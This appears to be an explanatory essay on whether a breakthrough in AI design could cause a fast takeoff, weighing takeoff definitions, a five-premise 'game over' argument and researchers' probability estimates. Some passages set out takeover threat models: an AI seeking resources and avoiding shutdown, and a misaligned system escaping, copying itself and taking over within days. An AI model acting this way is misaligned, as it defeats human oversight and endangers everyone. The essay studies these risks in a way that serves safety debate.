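# Would a sudden breakthrough in AI architecture cause a fast takeoff? What "game over" arguments assume

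## What do "takeoff", "discontinuity" and "architecture" mean?

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including learning new fields unaided. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best people in essentially every intellectual task. Nobody knows how long a takeoff would last. Some researchers expect it to last years, in which companies and governments could notice mistakes and correct them. Others think it could take days, and some of them think the cause would be the discovery of a much better design for AI than today's. In their scenario, the first system with the new design escapes human control before anyone can react. "Game over" is shorthand for that outcome.

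The main terms in this dispute each have several meanings, so two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether a takeoff would be "fast".

### How a language model works

Today's best-known AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are based on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. The network's architecture is how these layers work and connect. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer architecture, which a team at Google introduced in 2017. Each transformer layer has two steps. The first, attention, mixes into each token's list some information from the tokens before it, so that "bank" gets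 different numbers after "river" than after "savings". In the second, a small conventional neural network reworks each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to calculate a probability for every token that could come next.

Training starts from random weights. A program feeds the network a passage, compares its probabilities with the token that actually followed, works out which tiny change to each weight would have improved the prediction, and makes those changes. This procedure, called gradient descent, runs over trillions of tokens and produces a good predictor of text, but not yet a useful assistant. Developers therefore train the model further by giving it examples of good answers, rewarding it for answers that people prefer, and setting it mathematics or programming problems where a computer can check the result. Training compute is the total number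 of calculations in all these stages, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). After training, the weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use, though it can draw on the text it is given and on notes it has saved.

### What could be new about a new architecture

In the narrow sense, a new architecture changes only the structure of the network. Engineers might replace attention, which uses every earlier token, with a running summary of fixed size, which requires less computation on long texts. They would still use gradient descent to train the network to predict text.

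People also use the phrase for a new learning method, even though the network could still be a transformer. For example, a system might keep adjusting its weights while it works, or learn a skill from a handful of examples where an LLM needs thousands.

Or they mean a different kind of system altogether. In older versions of the takeoff debate, people often imagined AI as a hand-written program that could read and rewrite its own source code. The code that runs an LLM, by contrast, is fairly short, and the model's abilities are stored in billions of weights that nobody wrote and that researchers can only partly interpret.

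The "game over" argument requires a breakthrough that produces a qualitatively different kind of AI, in structure, learning method or both. This is usually called a "new design" or "new paradigm". A structural change that only halves the cost of training is also a new architecture, but it is no reason to expect the end of the world.

### Where the debate comes from

The idea of a runaway machine goes back to the statistician Irving John Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. This loop is now called recursive self-improvement. The modern dispute dates from late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI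 theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself very quickly to a level that left humanity behind, an event nicknamed "foom". In response, Hanson cited Douglas Engelbart, whose small team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and planned to use its tools to build better tools. The team did not displace anyone, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, not just a few key ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wide audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later argued for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that before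 anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world.

### Fast and slow

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, his categories are fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). People now generally call a takeoff lasting a few years slow and one lasting days to months fast. "Hard" and "soft" takeoff mean much the same as fast and slow, although some writers use "hard" for any sudden jump.

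Christiano proposed a definition that can be checked against statistics on world output, the value of everything the world's economy produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At growth of 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. So a slow takeoff includes a period of growth already far faster than normal, while a fast one reaches a one-year doubling without first completing such a period. The four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise fast takeoffs would count as slow too, because output also doubles over any four-year period that contains a one-year doubling.

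AI Impacts used a general version of the test to look for times in history when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found them only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, so even the industrial revolution counts as slow on this measure. Output figures for such distant times are close to guesswork.

A takeoff that is slow in this sense can still be very quick. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a simple economy in which AI substitutes perfectly for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output. AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the numbers are as follows.

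| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles over the first four years, and would more than double if human output also grew by a few per cent a year. The one-year doubling comes only after that, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. Yet AI output grows from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. In year 2, when most of the change is still to come, the economy is growing at 7%, a rate that some countries have sustained for decades.

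Christiano also argued that a slow takeoff means AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner", because weaker systems change the economy before superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this description in a long written exchange, in which Yudkowsky objected to the word "sooner". If superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way, Christiano is right, because a slow takeoff brings upheaval in the 2030s and a fast one brings little until 2040. But Yudkowsky denied that the arrival date is the same in both cases. In his picture, a fast takeoff might peak in 2035, while a slow one starts in 2034 but takes years longer to reach the same level of impact. (All these dates are only for illustration.)

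Both can be right, since they hold different things fixed. Christiano's comparison seems more useful for judging how much warning there would be, because it concerns how much AI visibly does before it becomes too powerful to correct. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that a fast takeoff comes with little warning, while a slow one leaves time to test AIs slightly below human level and to involve governments, though with many competing actors and nobody in charge of the result.

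Yudkowsky's more serious objection was that a takeoff might never show up in world output. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until the world ended abruptly. He gave the example of vaccines, which people could already design in a day. Bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly change the delivery date. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes the speed of a capabilities takeoff, which is how quickly AI itself improves around human level, from the speed of an impact takeoff, which is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows. Christiano's test measures impact, so it could miss a rapid gain in ability inside a laboratory, which is the event that people who fear a sudden breakthrough have in mind.

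### Breaks, speed and dates

A discontinuity is a jump well above what past progress predicted, which is a separate matter from how fast progress is. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. If scores on a test have risen by 2 points a year and one new system adds 20 at once, the jump is a ten-year discontinuity.

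The size of a discontinuity depends on what one measures. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed out that the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, almost had a self-sustaining chain reaction an hour before it reached one. He also cited AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, which used little new technique but still broke the trend in playing strength. Calling AI progress "continuous" therefore means little without naming the quantity being measured.

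AI ability can grow along a smooth curve and still pass through the human range in weeks. Suppose an AI's ability, on some scale, takes 24 months to double, and every later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first five doublings take almost four years in total, and the next three take about 40 days. If those three cover the distance from an ordinary worker to the best expert, AI passes through the whole human range in that time with no break in the curve, and anyone who had spotted the pattern early could have predicted the date.

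A discontinuity can also happen without a fast takeoff. Suppose AI scores rise by 1 point a year, reach 20, and then jump to 35 overnight when someone finds a better design. That is a fifteen-year discontinuity, because the jump would have taken fifteen years at the old pace. But if the human range starts at 50 and the old pace resumes, AI will need another fifteen years to reach it.

How much time people have to prepare depends heavily on how wide the range of human intelligence is. *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?* gives an example with made-up dates in which computers match rats in 2020, chimps in 2035 and a "village idiot" in 2050, then need only four more years to match the average person and one more to match Einstein. Someone who waits for AI of average human ability to start preparing has one year until AI matches Einstein and about six years until superintelligence.

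People in the field use "timelines" to mean how soon AGI will arrive, which is a separate question from how fast takeoff will be. AGI could arrive in 2028 and take five years to become superintelligence, or arrive in 2060 and take five days. But the two may be linked. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early than if it comes late.

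### A jump to AGI, or a jump from it

Another ambiguity that bears directly on architecture is whether the sudden change leads to AGI or follows it. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) separated these two hypotheses, which people tend to run together. Under "sudden emergence", AGI arrives abruptly after a long run of systems that mattered little. Under "explosive aftermath", AGI's abilities increase very rapidly once it exists. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes the first as a discontinuity "to (rather than from) AGI", and adds that people who speak of a "hard takeoff" often leave it unclear which of the two they mean.

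A fast takeoff and a discontinuity can each happen without the other. AI might improve steadily for a decade, taking over one job after another, and then multiply its abilities within weeks once it does all of its own research. Or a laboratory might discover a design for an AI that works as well as a good engineer, but then take years to improve it because each further step needs new chip factories.

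Yudkowsky's posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky contain arguments for both sudden emergence and fast growth afterwards. The argument for sudden emergence is that chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA with humans but have nothing like human technology. Yudkowsky took this as only a light suggestion of "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". Recursive self-improvement is mainly about the aftermath, and Yudkowsky compared it to interest on savings. A constant gain of *m* per year adds up to *y* = *mt* after *t* years, which is a straight line. If the gains are reinvested, so that growth is proportional to the current total (*dy*/*dt* = *my*), the total grows exponentially, as *y* = *e*^(*mt*).

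The claim that a breakthrough in architecture will cause a fast takeoff is mainly a claim about sudden emergence. In the usual story, human researchers find a new design that takes AI from modest ability to AGI in one step. What follows depends on how much AI research the AGI can do and how quickly that research improves AI. An LLM that had reached the same ability through small improvements might set off the same explosion. The design still affects how suddenly AGI arrives. In the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky allowed that systems made of "giant layer cakes of transformers" fit a gradual path somewhat better, but said this was different for a program like MuZero, which DeepMind trained to master games by planning and playing. The two hypotheses could also both be true. If LLMs are doing much of the research by then, they may find the new design themselves, and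 the jump to AGI would come during an acceleration already under way.

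## What does the "game over" argument claim, step by step?

The argument that a better design for AI could end in catastrophe within weeks has five premises:

1. A far better design than today's exists, and nobody has found it yet.
2. Somebody finds it abruptly, perhaps a small group or a single researcher.
3. The first system that works with the new design goes from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly.
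4. Its goals conflict with human interests, and its developers do not correct them in time.
5. Nobody can stop it.

Anyone who accepts all five premises has to accept the conclusion. But people who make the argument rarely set it out like this, and some of the best-known versions don't use the first three.

### What each premise involves

Premise 1 is partly about timing. If LLMs become superintelligent through ordinary improvement before anyone finds the better design, the discovery will come too late to cause the takeoff. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, however much companies scale them up, and that a design closer to the human brain will.

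Premise 2 requires most of the new design's benefit to come with the last idea or two. A far better design could also arrive gradually, for instance through fifty ideas that each help a little. Byrnes concedes that sudden gains are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, which somebody could have invented years earlier. He also cites causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. Byrnes expects people to discover the new design, with LLMs helping only as a search engine does. If AI systems discover it instead, very capable AI will already exist, but Byrnes doubts that this would matter much, because the danger he worries about begins after the discovery.

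People who accept premise 3 disagree about what "very quickly" means. Some expect hours or days. Byrnes allows anything from zero to two years between the point where the new design seems irrelevant to AGI and the point where it is superintelligent. The gap could be zero because a single training run might take the design from one point to the other. Two years is longer than a fast takeoff usually means, but he expects hardly anyone to be using the system during that time, so the public might get no more warning than in a takeoff of a few weeks.

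Premise 4 claims that the system's goals will conflict with ours and that nobody will fix the problem in time. The usual argument for the first claim is that developers reward an AI for its behaviour and cannot directly choose what it wants, and that an AI with almost any goal can pursue it better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. The second claim is more likely to be true if takeoff is fast and gives little warning, because a developer who sees no problem has no reason to delay.

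Premise 5 also has two parts. People might be unable to stop the system because it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others. Or they might stop one system but be unable to prevent the next. Byrnes expects training a superintelligence to need only about one gaming graphics card, so he thinks tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could do it once the design is known. Shutting down one laboratory would then achieve very little. If the design needs a huge data centre instead, governments have far fewer places to watch.

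### Two meanings of "game over"

"Game over" can mean that a failure would be irreversible, or that failure is nearly certain. These claims differ because an irreversible failure can still be unlikely. For example, a parachutist without a reserve cannot recover if the main parachute fails, but main parachutes open on nearly every jump.

The claim that failure is irreversible rests mostly on premise 5. That claim can be true even if the AI will probably turn out well, and it is enough to justify a lot of caution, since nobody would get to learn from the mistake. The claim that failure is nearly certain also requires premise 4 to be very likely, meaning that developers would almost always get the AI's goals wrong.

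Still, the risk of an irreversible failure adds up over many systems. Suppose each new superintelligent system has a 5% chance of causing an unrecoverable catastrophe, regardless of how the others behave. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 95% after one system, but only about 36% (0.95^20) after twenty. So someone can think each system will probably be safe and still expect disaster, if people keep building them and the early ones do nothing to make the later ones safer. The second condition is doubtful, because a well-behaved superintelligence would probably help a great deal in protecting people from a badly behaved one.

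Byrnes believes both claims. He thinks a superintelligence will not care whether humans live or die unless researchers first make a technical breakthrough, and he is baffled that so many of his colleagues put the chance of doom at 50% or less.

### The main versions

In the oldest version, a small team with little computing power writes a "seed AI", a first program that is good at improving itself. Within days, weeks or perhaps months, it has rewritten itself into a superintelligence. This version needs only a fairly weak form of premise 1, because the first design doesn't have to be brilliant, only good enough to start recursive self-improvement. The archived wiki page *AI Takeoff* lists two reasons Yudkowsky gave for expecting a sudden rise: there may be large overhangs, meaning resources already in place that an improved AI could use at once, and small improvements to a mind may greatly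 increase its general intelligence.

Byrnes keeps most of this story but drops the self-improvement. To explain the difference, he uses a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Suppose the next big step takes 1,000 researcher-years. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers who can divide the work perfectly needs a year. If AI then does the work of 100,000 researchers, the step takes less than four days. It takes the same time if the laboratory keeps its 1,000 researchers but switches to a design for which the step needs only 10 researcher-years. The seed AI story depends on an increase in optimization power, whereas Byrnes's story depends on a drop in recalcitrance. He accepts that self-improvement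 might follow, but thinks it would only shorten a period that was already short. He argues that by the time an AI is that good at AI research, it will be just as good at everything else, and the critical part will be over.

Yudkowsky has since made a claim that is much less specific about design. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he made what he called a wild guess that something smarter than humanity would come after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". If the number is zero, premise 1 is unnecessary, because companies will reach that point by improving their existing systems. If it is one or two, premise 3 still does not follow, because the transformer did not cause a sudden jump, and five years passed between its invention and ChatGPT.

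The next breakthrough might take effect sooner than that. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) attributes most of those five years to scaling up, which AI companies have now done, so a frontier laboratory could quickly give a new design enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. The post still does not predict a jump, because in the past new designs let progress continue when an old one stopped improving with scale. It predicts that if LLMs stop improving, companies will spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already have, and progress will then resume at the old rate from where LLMs left off. The post therefore takes premise 1 seriously without accepting premise 3, and it considers a new paradigm no more alarming than another few years of ordinary progress, which it does find alarming.

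In *Eli's shortform feed*, Tyre, strategy director at the AI risk research organisation Palisade Research, contrasts two possible worlds. In the first, we already have every idea needed for superintelligence, and LLMs gradually rise from the level of an intern to that of a great researcher. The final stages might take only weeks, but progress would be basically continuous and would need a huge industrial process that governments could regulate. In the second, a crucial idea is missing until somebody adds it to an LLM that already knows far more and works far faster than any person. If the resulting system has bad goals, Tyre expects it to escape, copy itself a million times and take over within hours or days. Regulation would be very hard in this world because the breakthrough depends on one researcher having the right idea.

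Tyre does not claim to know which world we live in. In a separate note, he wrote that a gradual takeoff currently "feels realistic" to him, but he stressed that this was an impression, not a considered view.

The two worlds are probably not the only options, because a missing idea can be crucial and still work badly at first. One respondent to Tyre cites reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, and calls them arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of the previous year and a half. Yet OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, long before it released its first reasoning model, o1, and progress remained very continuous. If the next missing idea develops the same way, Tyre's second world will look a lot like his first.

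Tyre's and Byrnes's versions also differ in who might cause the disaster. Tyre's missing piece is added to an existing LLM, so the disaster would most likely happen at a large AI company. Byrnes's design learns from scratch on cheap hardware, so it could happen almost anywhere.

The version written for the widest audience is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which helped publicize the book. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone will die. In their view, this holds whether the system is an LLM or something new, and whether it took two weeks or ten years to develop.

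| Version | 1. Better design | 2. Abrupt discovery | 3. Very quick rise | 4. Conflicting goals | 5. Nobody can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed AI | yes, but it can start weak | yes | yes, by self-improvement | yes | yes |
| Yudkowsky's TED talk | only if LLMs fall short | no | no | yes | yes |
| The 2025 book | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Byrnes | yes | yes | yes, without self-improvement | yes | yes |
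| Tyre's second world | yes, one missing piece | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Evidence against a sudden breakthrough therefore counts against Byrnes and Tyre's second world but has little effect on the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that every new technology in history arrived gradually and still keep their conclusion.

### What odds do people give?

Few people have given numerical estimates for any of this, and those estimates are mostly for different events, so they often can't be compared directly. The most detailed ones come from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Byrnes's post in 2025.

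| Source | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | A small team with less computing power than 32 H100s (Nvidia's data-centre chips) builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI | about 3% |
| Greenblatt | A sudden change of design or burst of better algorithms causes a jump worth at least two years of AI progress, before AI can do all AI research | about 10% |
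| Greenblatt | The same kind of jump happens at any time before extreme superintelligence | about 20% |
| Greenblatt | LLMs are the key route to AGI, or to AI that does all AI research, given that AGI comes before 2035 | about 65% |
| Reply to Tyre | A big breakthrough in algorithms over about a month leads to very powerful AI from a starting point well below that | about 10% |
| Reply to Tyre | Very powerful AI arrives when a change of design or algorithms less than a year old has made progress much faster, perhaps only briefly | about 40% |
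| Astral Codex Ten | Someone finds a new paradigm as important as the transformer within three years | 25% |
| Astral Codex Ten | Someone finds a new paradigm as important as deep learning within five years | 25% |

These events concern premises 1 to 3. None of them includes a catastrophe, so a person could accept any of the figures and still expect the resulting AI to be friendly.

Greenblatt's 3% estimate is for a scenario close to the old seed AI story, with a tiny team, little hardware and less than two weeks. It also assumes that other groups are not deliberately holding back for a long time, for example because of regulation. He said his forecast would be slightly higher, out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely.

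His 10% and 20% are for a much broader event, since a jump worth two years of progress could happen inside a large company and take longer than two weeks. He thinks such a jump might be equivalent to about 400 times more effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Whether it would be dangerous depends on how advanced AI already is, because a two-year jump would take AI past superintelligence if that were one year away at the current pace, but would leave eight more years of work if it were ten years away. The gap between the two estimates means that about half of the risk he sees comes after AI has taken over AI research, when today's researchers would no longer be making the discovery.

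Greenblatt puts a 65% chance on LLMs being the key route to AGI, which leaves 35% for everything else. He puts only a 10% chance on a large jump before AI can do all AI research. The conditions differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but he seems to expect most new designs to arrive without a big jump. His main reason is that people usually get a bad version of a technology before a good one. He put the chance that scaling LLMs would be enough for superintelligence much lower, at perhaps 30%.

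Greenblatt also considered how much recent history should change people's minds. AI has attracted enormous investment before superintelligence, which the gradual story gave reason to expect and the old story did not. He thought this evidence favoured the gradual story by about two to one. An update of that size lowers the probability of the old story to 33% for someone who started at 50%. For someone who started at 90%, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, which is still 82%. This is one reason why people who were confident in the old story in 2008 may have hardly changed their minds.

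The two 25% figures from Astral Codex Ten come from a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, which says that something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. In one common form, the chance that it lasts at least another *x* years is *t*/(*t* + *x*). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance that no equally important paradigm appears within three years is 9/12, or 75%, and the chance that one does is 25%. For deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within a little over five years. The method is very rough because it uses only the age of the last breakthrough and no information about whether a better design exists. The post treats its dates as late estimates, since there are far more AI researchers now than there used to be.

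Byrnes gave no percentage for his scenario in the post. In a February 2026 interview, he said that if he had to pick a number for "P(doom)", the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, he would pick 90%, with all sorts of caveats. That figure covers every route to disaster, not only the one his five premises describe.

### Multiplying the premises

One can estimate how likely it is that all five premises are true by estimating the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplying the results. The figures below are invented to illustrate the method.

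| Premise | Chance, if the earlier ones are true | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Better design exists | 60% | 60% |
| 2. Abrupt discovery | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Very quick rise | 30% | 7.2% |
| 4. Conflicting goals, not corrected | 50% | 3.6% |
| 5. Nobody can stop it | 70% | 2.5% |

Although three of the five premises are at least as likely as not, the probability that all five hold is only 2.5%. This total is proportional to the probability of each premise, so raising the third from 30% to 90% triples it to 7.6%, and certainty about the third would raise it only to 8.4%. A high total requires confidence in every premise. Someone who gives each premise 90% gets a total of 59%, and reaching 90% requires about 98% for each.

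We can conclude that the argument is weak from its many steps only if people assume the earlier premises when they estimate how likely the later ones are, which is hard to do. The same facts about intelligence could make several of the premises true together.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that intelligence depends on one simple principle that nobody has found. If it does, premises 1, 2 and 3 each have a 90% chance of being true. If intelligence is instead a large collection of separate tricks, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those three figures gives 12.5%. The correct probability that all three are true is the average of 0.9^3 and 0.1^3, which is 36.5%, almost three times as much. Multiplying conditional probabilities also gives 36.5%. Premise 1 has a 50% chance. If it is true, the simple principle becomes much more likely, which raises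 premise 2 to 82%. If both are true, premise 3 rises to 89%.

Premises 4 and 5 depend on the earlier ones too. A system that becomes superhuman in a week leaves its developers less time to notice bad goals than one that takes five years, and leaves everyone else less time to prepare a defence. But the same development can make an earlier premise more likely and a later one less likely. If LLMs have become excellent researchers and find the new design themselves, an abrupt discovery may be more likely, but the world will also have better tools for detecting a dangerous system and securing its computers.

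The product is also only the chance of catastrophe by this route. Yudkowsky and Soares would still expect everyone to die if LLMs reached superintelligence over the next ten years through ordinary improvement, without a sudden breakthrough in design.

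## Is there a far better design still to be found?

The human brain is the main evidence that AI could have a far better design than the LLM. It runs on about 20 watts, learns a language from a tiny fraction of the text an LLM needs, and keeps learning for decades. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning method that LLMs lack and nobody has found yet.

### The argument from the brain

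Byrnes starts with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of neurons. He thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and can learn vision, language or movement. The algorithm can't be very long, because its instructions have to fit in a small genome. Most of it must also be older than humanity, since evolution had little time to change the brain after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science, computers and rockets using this one design, without modification.

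There are now 8 billion copies of the human brain, and a person who wants to become an industrial designer or steer a new kind of remote-controlled robot works out how without anybody running a research project first. Byrnes expects the same of a future AI. He thinks most LLM researchers are too conservative because they still expect somebody, even if that is another AI, to adapt AI to each new job.

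The genome step is the strongest. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which take roughly 750 megabytes to store at two bits each. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and storing even one bit for each would take more than 12,000 gigabytes. Genes therefore can't specify an adult's connections one by one, and learning has to supply most of them.

But a genome that is small compared with the brain can still hold a complicated algorithm. One commenter on Byrnes's post estimated that the part that codes for the brain is about a megabyte, enough for some 20,000 lines of computer code, whereas the core of an LLM takes a few hundred. Greenblatt similarly thinks the brain looks much more complex than an LLM, even counting only the parts that matter for general intelligence, and that it would work far worse if stripped down to an LLM's level of complexity.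 He added that a simple core does not guarantee quick progress, since LLMs took many years of research even though a 30-page guide could explain most of how a modern one works.

Another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on about 20 separate innovations. Evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so it is unlikely to produce a design that does nothing until all its parts are in place. Byrnes replied that the cortex is what matters, and that AI researchers already know about most of the other useful parts, such as learning from errors in predicted reward. They disagree about whether the better design is simple, but both could be right that it exists.

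The uniformity of the cortex shows that one method can learn many things, as do transformers, which repeat the same kind of layer dozens of times and can learn text, images or sound. No one knows what the cortex computes. Byrnes takes this as a sign that a very different algorithm remains undiscovered, because a correct theory of the cortex would let people build simulations that do what it does, and existing simulations are toys. One critic replied that we might not recognize a familiar algorithm in such a strange biological form, and cited the researcher Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has already revealed much about how the cortex works.

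The comparison with chimpanzees could support either side. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so perhaps the design hardly changed and most of the gain came from scale, which is roughly what LLM companies are betting on. People with brains like ours also lived for well over 100,000 years before they invented farming. Later achievements such as rockets needed not only those brains but also writing, schools and billions of people who could build on each other's work.

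The brain proves that a physical system can learn more than an LLM from less data, but its method may be complicated or take a lot of computation to run on computer chips.

### Is AI already close to the limit?

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written at length on brains and AI hardware, argued in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) that a sudden, enormous gain is unlikely because AI is no longer a young field. Early in a technology's life, engineers can improve one thing without making anything else worse. Later they approach the Pareto frontier, where improving one thing makes another worse, as when a heavier car is safer but burns more fuel. Cannell gives the example of video games, where programmers found the limits of each new console within a few years, and even a genius could never get a modern game engine to run on an Atari 2600.

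He thinks intelligence is similar. Evolution produced similar brain circuits in several separate lineages, and researchers have since rediscovered the same general solution, large neural networks that learn approximate probabilities. A design thousands of times more efficient would have to be fully general, very hard to find, and well suited to chips that manufacturers increasingly tailor to the current design.

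Cannell and Byrnes disagree most clearly about how much training compute human-level AI needs.

| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Byrnes: human-level AI with the new design | about 2 × 10^22 |
| Greenblatt: all the computation in a human lifetime | about 3 × 10^23 |
| Cannell: human-level AI | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| GPT-4, trained in 2022 | 2 × 10^25 |

Cannell bases his figure on the brain's activity. He assumes 10^14 synaptic events per second, treats them as equivalent to up to 10^16 operations per second on a chip, and multiplies by the billion seconds in 32 years. That gives up to 10^25 operations, and uncertainty about memory speed widens the range. His estimate is 50 to 5,000 times higher than Byrnes's.

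If Cannell is right, GPT-4 had already used about as much computation as a person does while growing up. But GPT-4 was worse than a competent adult at many jobs, despite having read thousands of times more, which suggests that the brain makes better use of its computation. Cannell could answer that evolution gave the brain a head start. One weakness of his Atari analogy is that programmers can see when they have run out of tricks on a fixed machine, whereas nobody knows how much intelligence a modern chip could support.

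Attempts to replace the transformer provide more direct evidence. The critic who cited Millidge pointed out that rivals such as Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM match the transformer without clearly beating it, as if they all shared the same bottleneck. This is good evidence that rearranging the network won't help enormously, but much weaker evidence about new learning methods, because researchers trained all these rivals by gradient descent on large amounts of text.

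### Do LLMs lack an ingredient?

Critics of LLMs usually mention two weaknesses. The first is poor data efficiency, meaning that LLMs learn little from each example. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, while an LLM trains on trillions. This weakness matters most where data is scarce, as with a new field of science or the habits of a particular office.

The gap may exist partly because companies with a whole internet of text have had little reason to train on less. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate between the AI researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, Demski said that the BabyLM Challenge had changed his mind about this. Entrants in that competition train language models on about as many words as a child hears. By making some changes to the transformer and training on the same text repeatedly, they reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's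 2019 model. That's a big improvement in data efficiency, but GPT-2 wrote far less sensibly than a twelve-year-old.

The other weakness is the lack of continual learning, which means updating from experience after deployment. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a model that spends a week learning a company's software has to rely on its notes the next week, whereas a new employee would remember. Developers could keep training the model on its own experience, but new training tends to overwrite old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In practice, most lasting learning happens only when developers train the next version of the model. A system that solved this could improve every day, and one copy could pass on what it learned to all the others.

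Notes and long inputs are a better substitute than they sound. Latent Space, a newsletter with early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found that the model could stay coherent over billions of tokens of work in a single thread while managing 20 to 50 other agents.

Byrnes's deeper objection is that LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text and so can't go far beyond what humans know. Children don't need anyone to imitate. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas an LLM trained on text without grammar would never start producing grammatical text.

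Demski answered that each new stage of training has raised the limit on what models can do. A model that only imitates is limited to what people can write. If people reward the answers they prefer, the limit becomes what people can recognize as good, and if a computer checks the answers, the model can find solutions that no person knew. Benson-Tilsen was unconvinced. He thought a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas that evolution found and researchers haven't, and he saw LLMs' poor performance on truly new problems as a sign of this. Demski agreed that they performed poorly on such problems and said the models he had tried kept producing proofs with a hidden logical error.

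The claim that LLMs can only repeat what people already know is now hard to defend. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's newest model solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

AI models have also become much better at long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That task length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

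Ordinary office work has been harder for AI models. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

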